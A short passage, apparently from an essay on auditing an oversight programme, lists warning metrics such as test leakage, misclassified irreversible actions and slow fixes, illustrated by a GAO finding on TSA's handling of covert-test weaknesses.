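- **The gap between tests run by the team and tests run by outsiders.** A growing gap suggests that the team's own tests have become familiar or have leaked.
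- **The number of actions classed as irreversible.** If it falls from 50 a week to 20 and nobody has made anything reversible, someone is probably sorting actions into the wrong category.
- **The time between finding a problem and fixing it.**

TSA did badly on the last of these. In 2015 it set up a process for fixing security weaknesses, and its inspectors submitted nine that they had found through covert tests. According to GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), officials took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. By September 2018 they had not formally resolved any of the nine.
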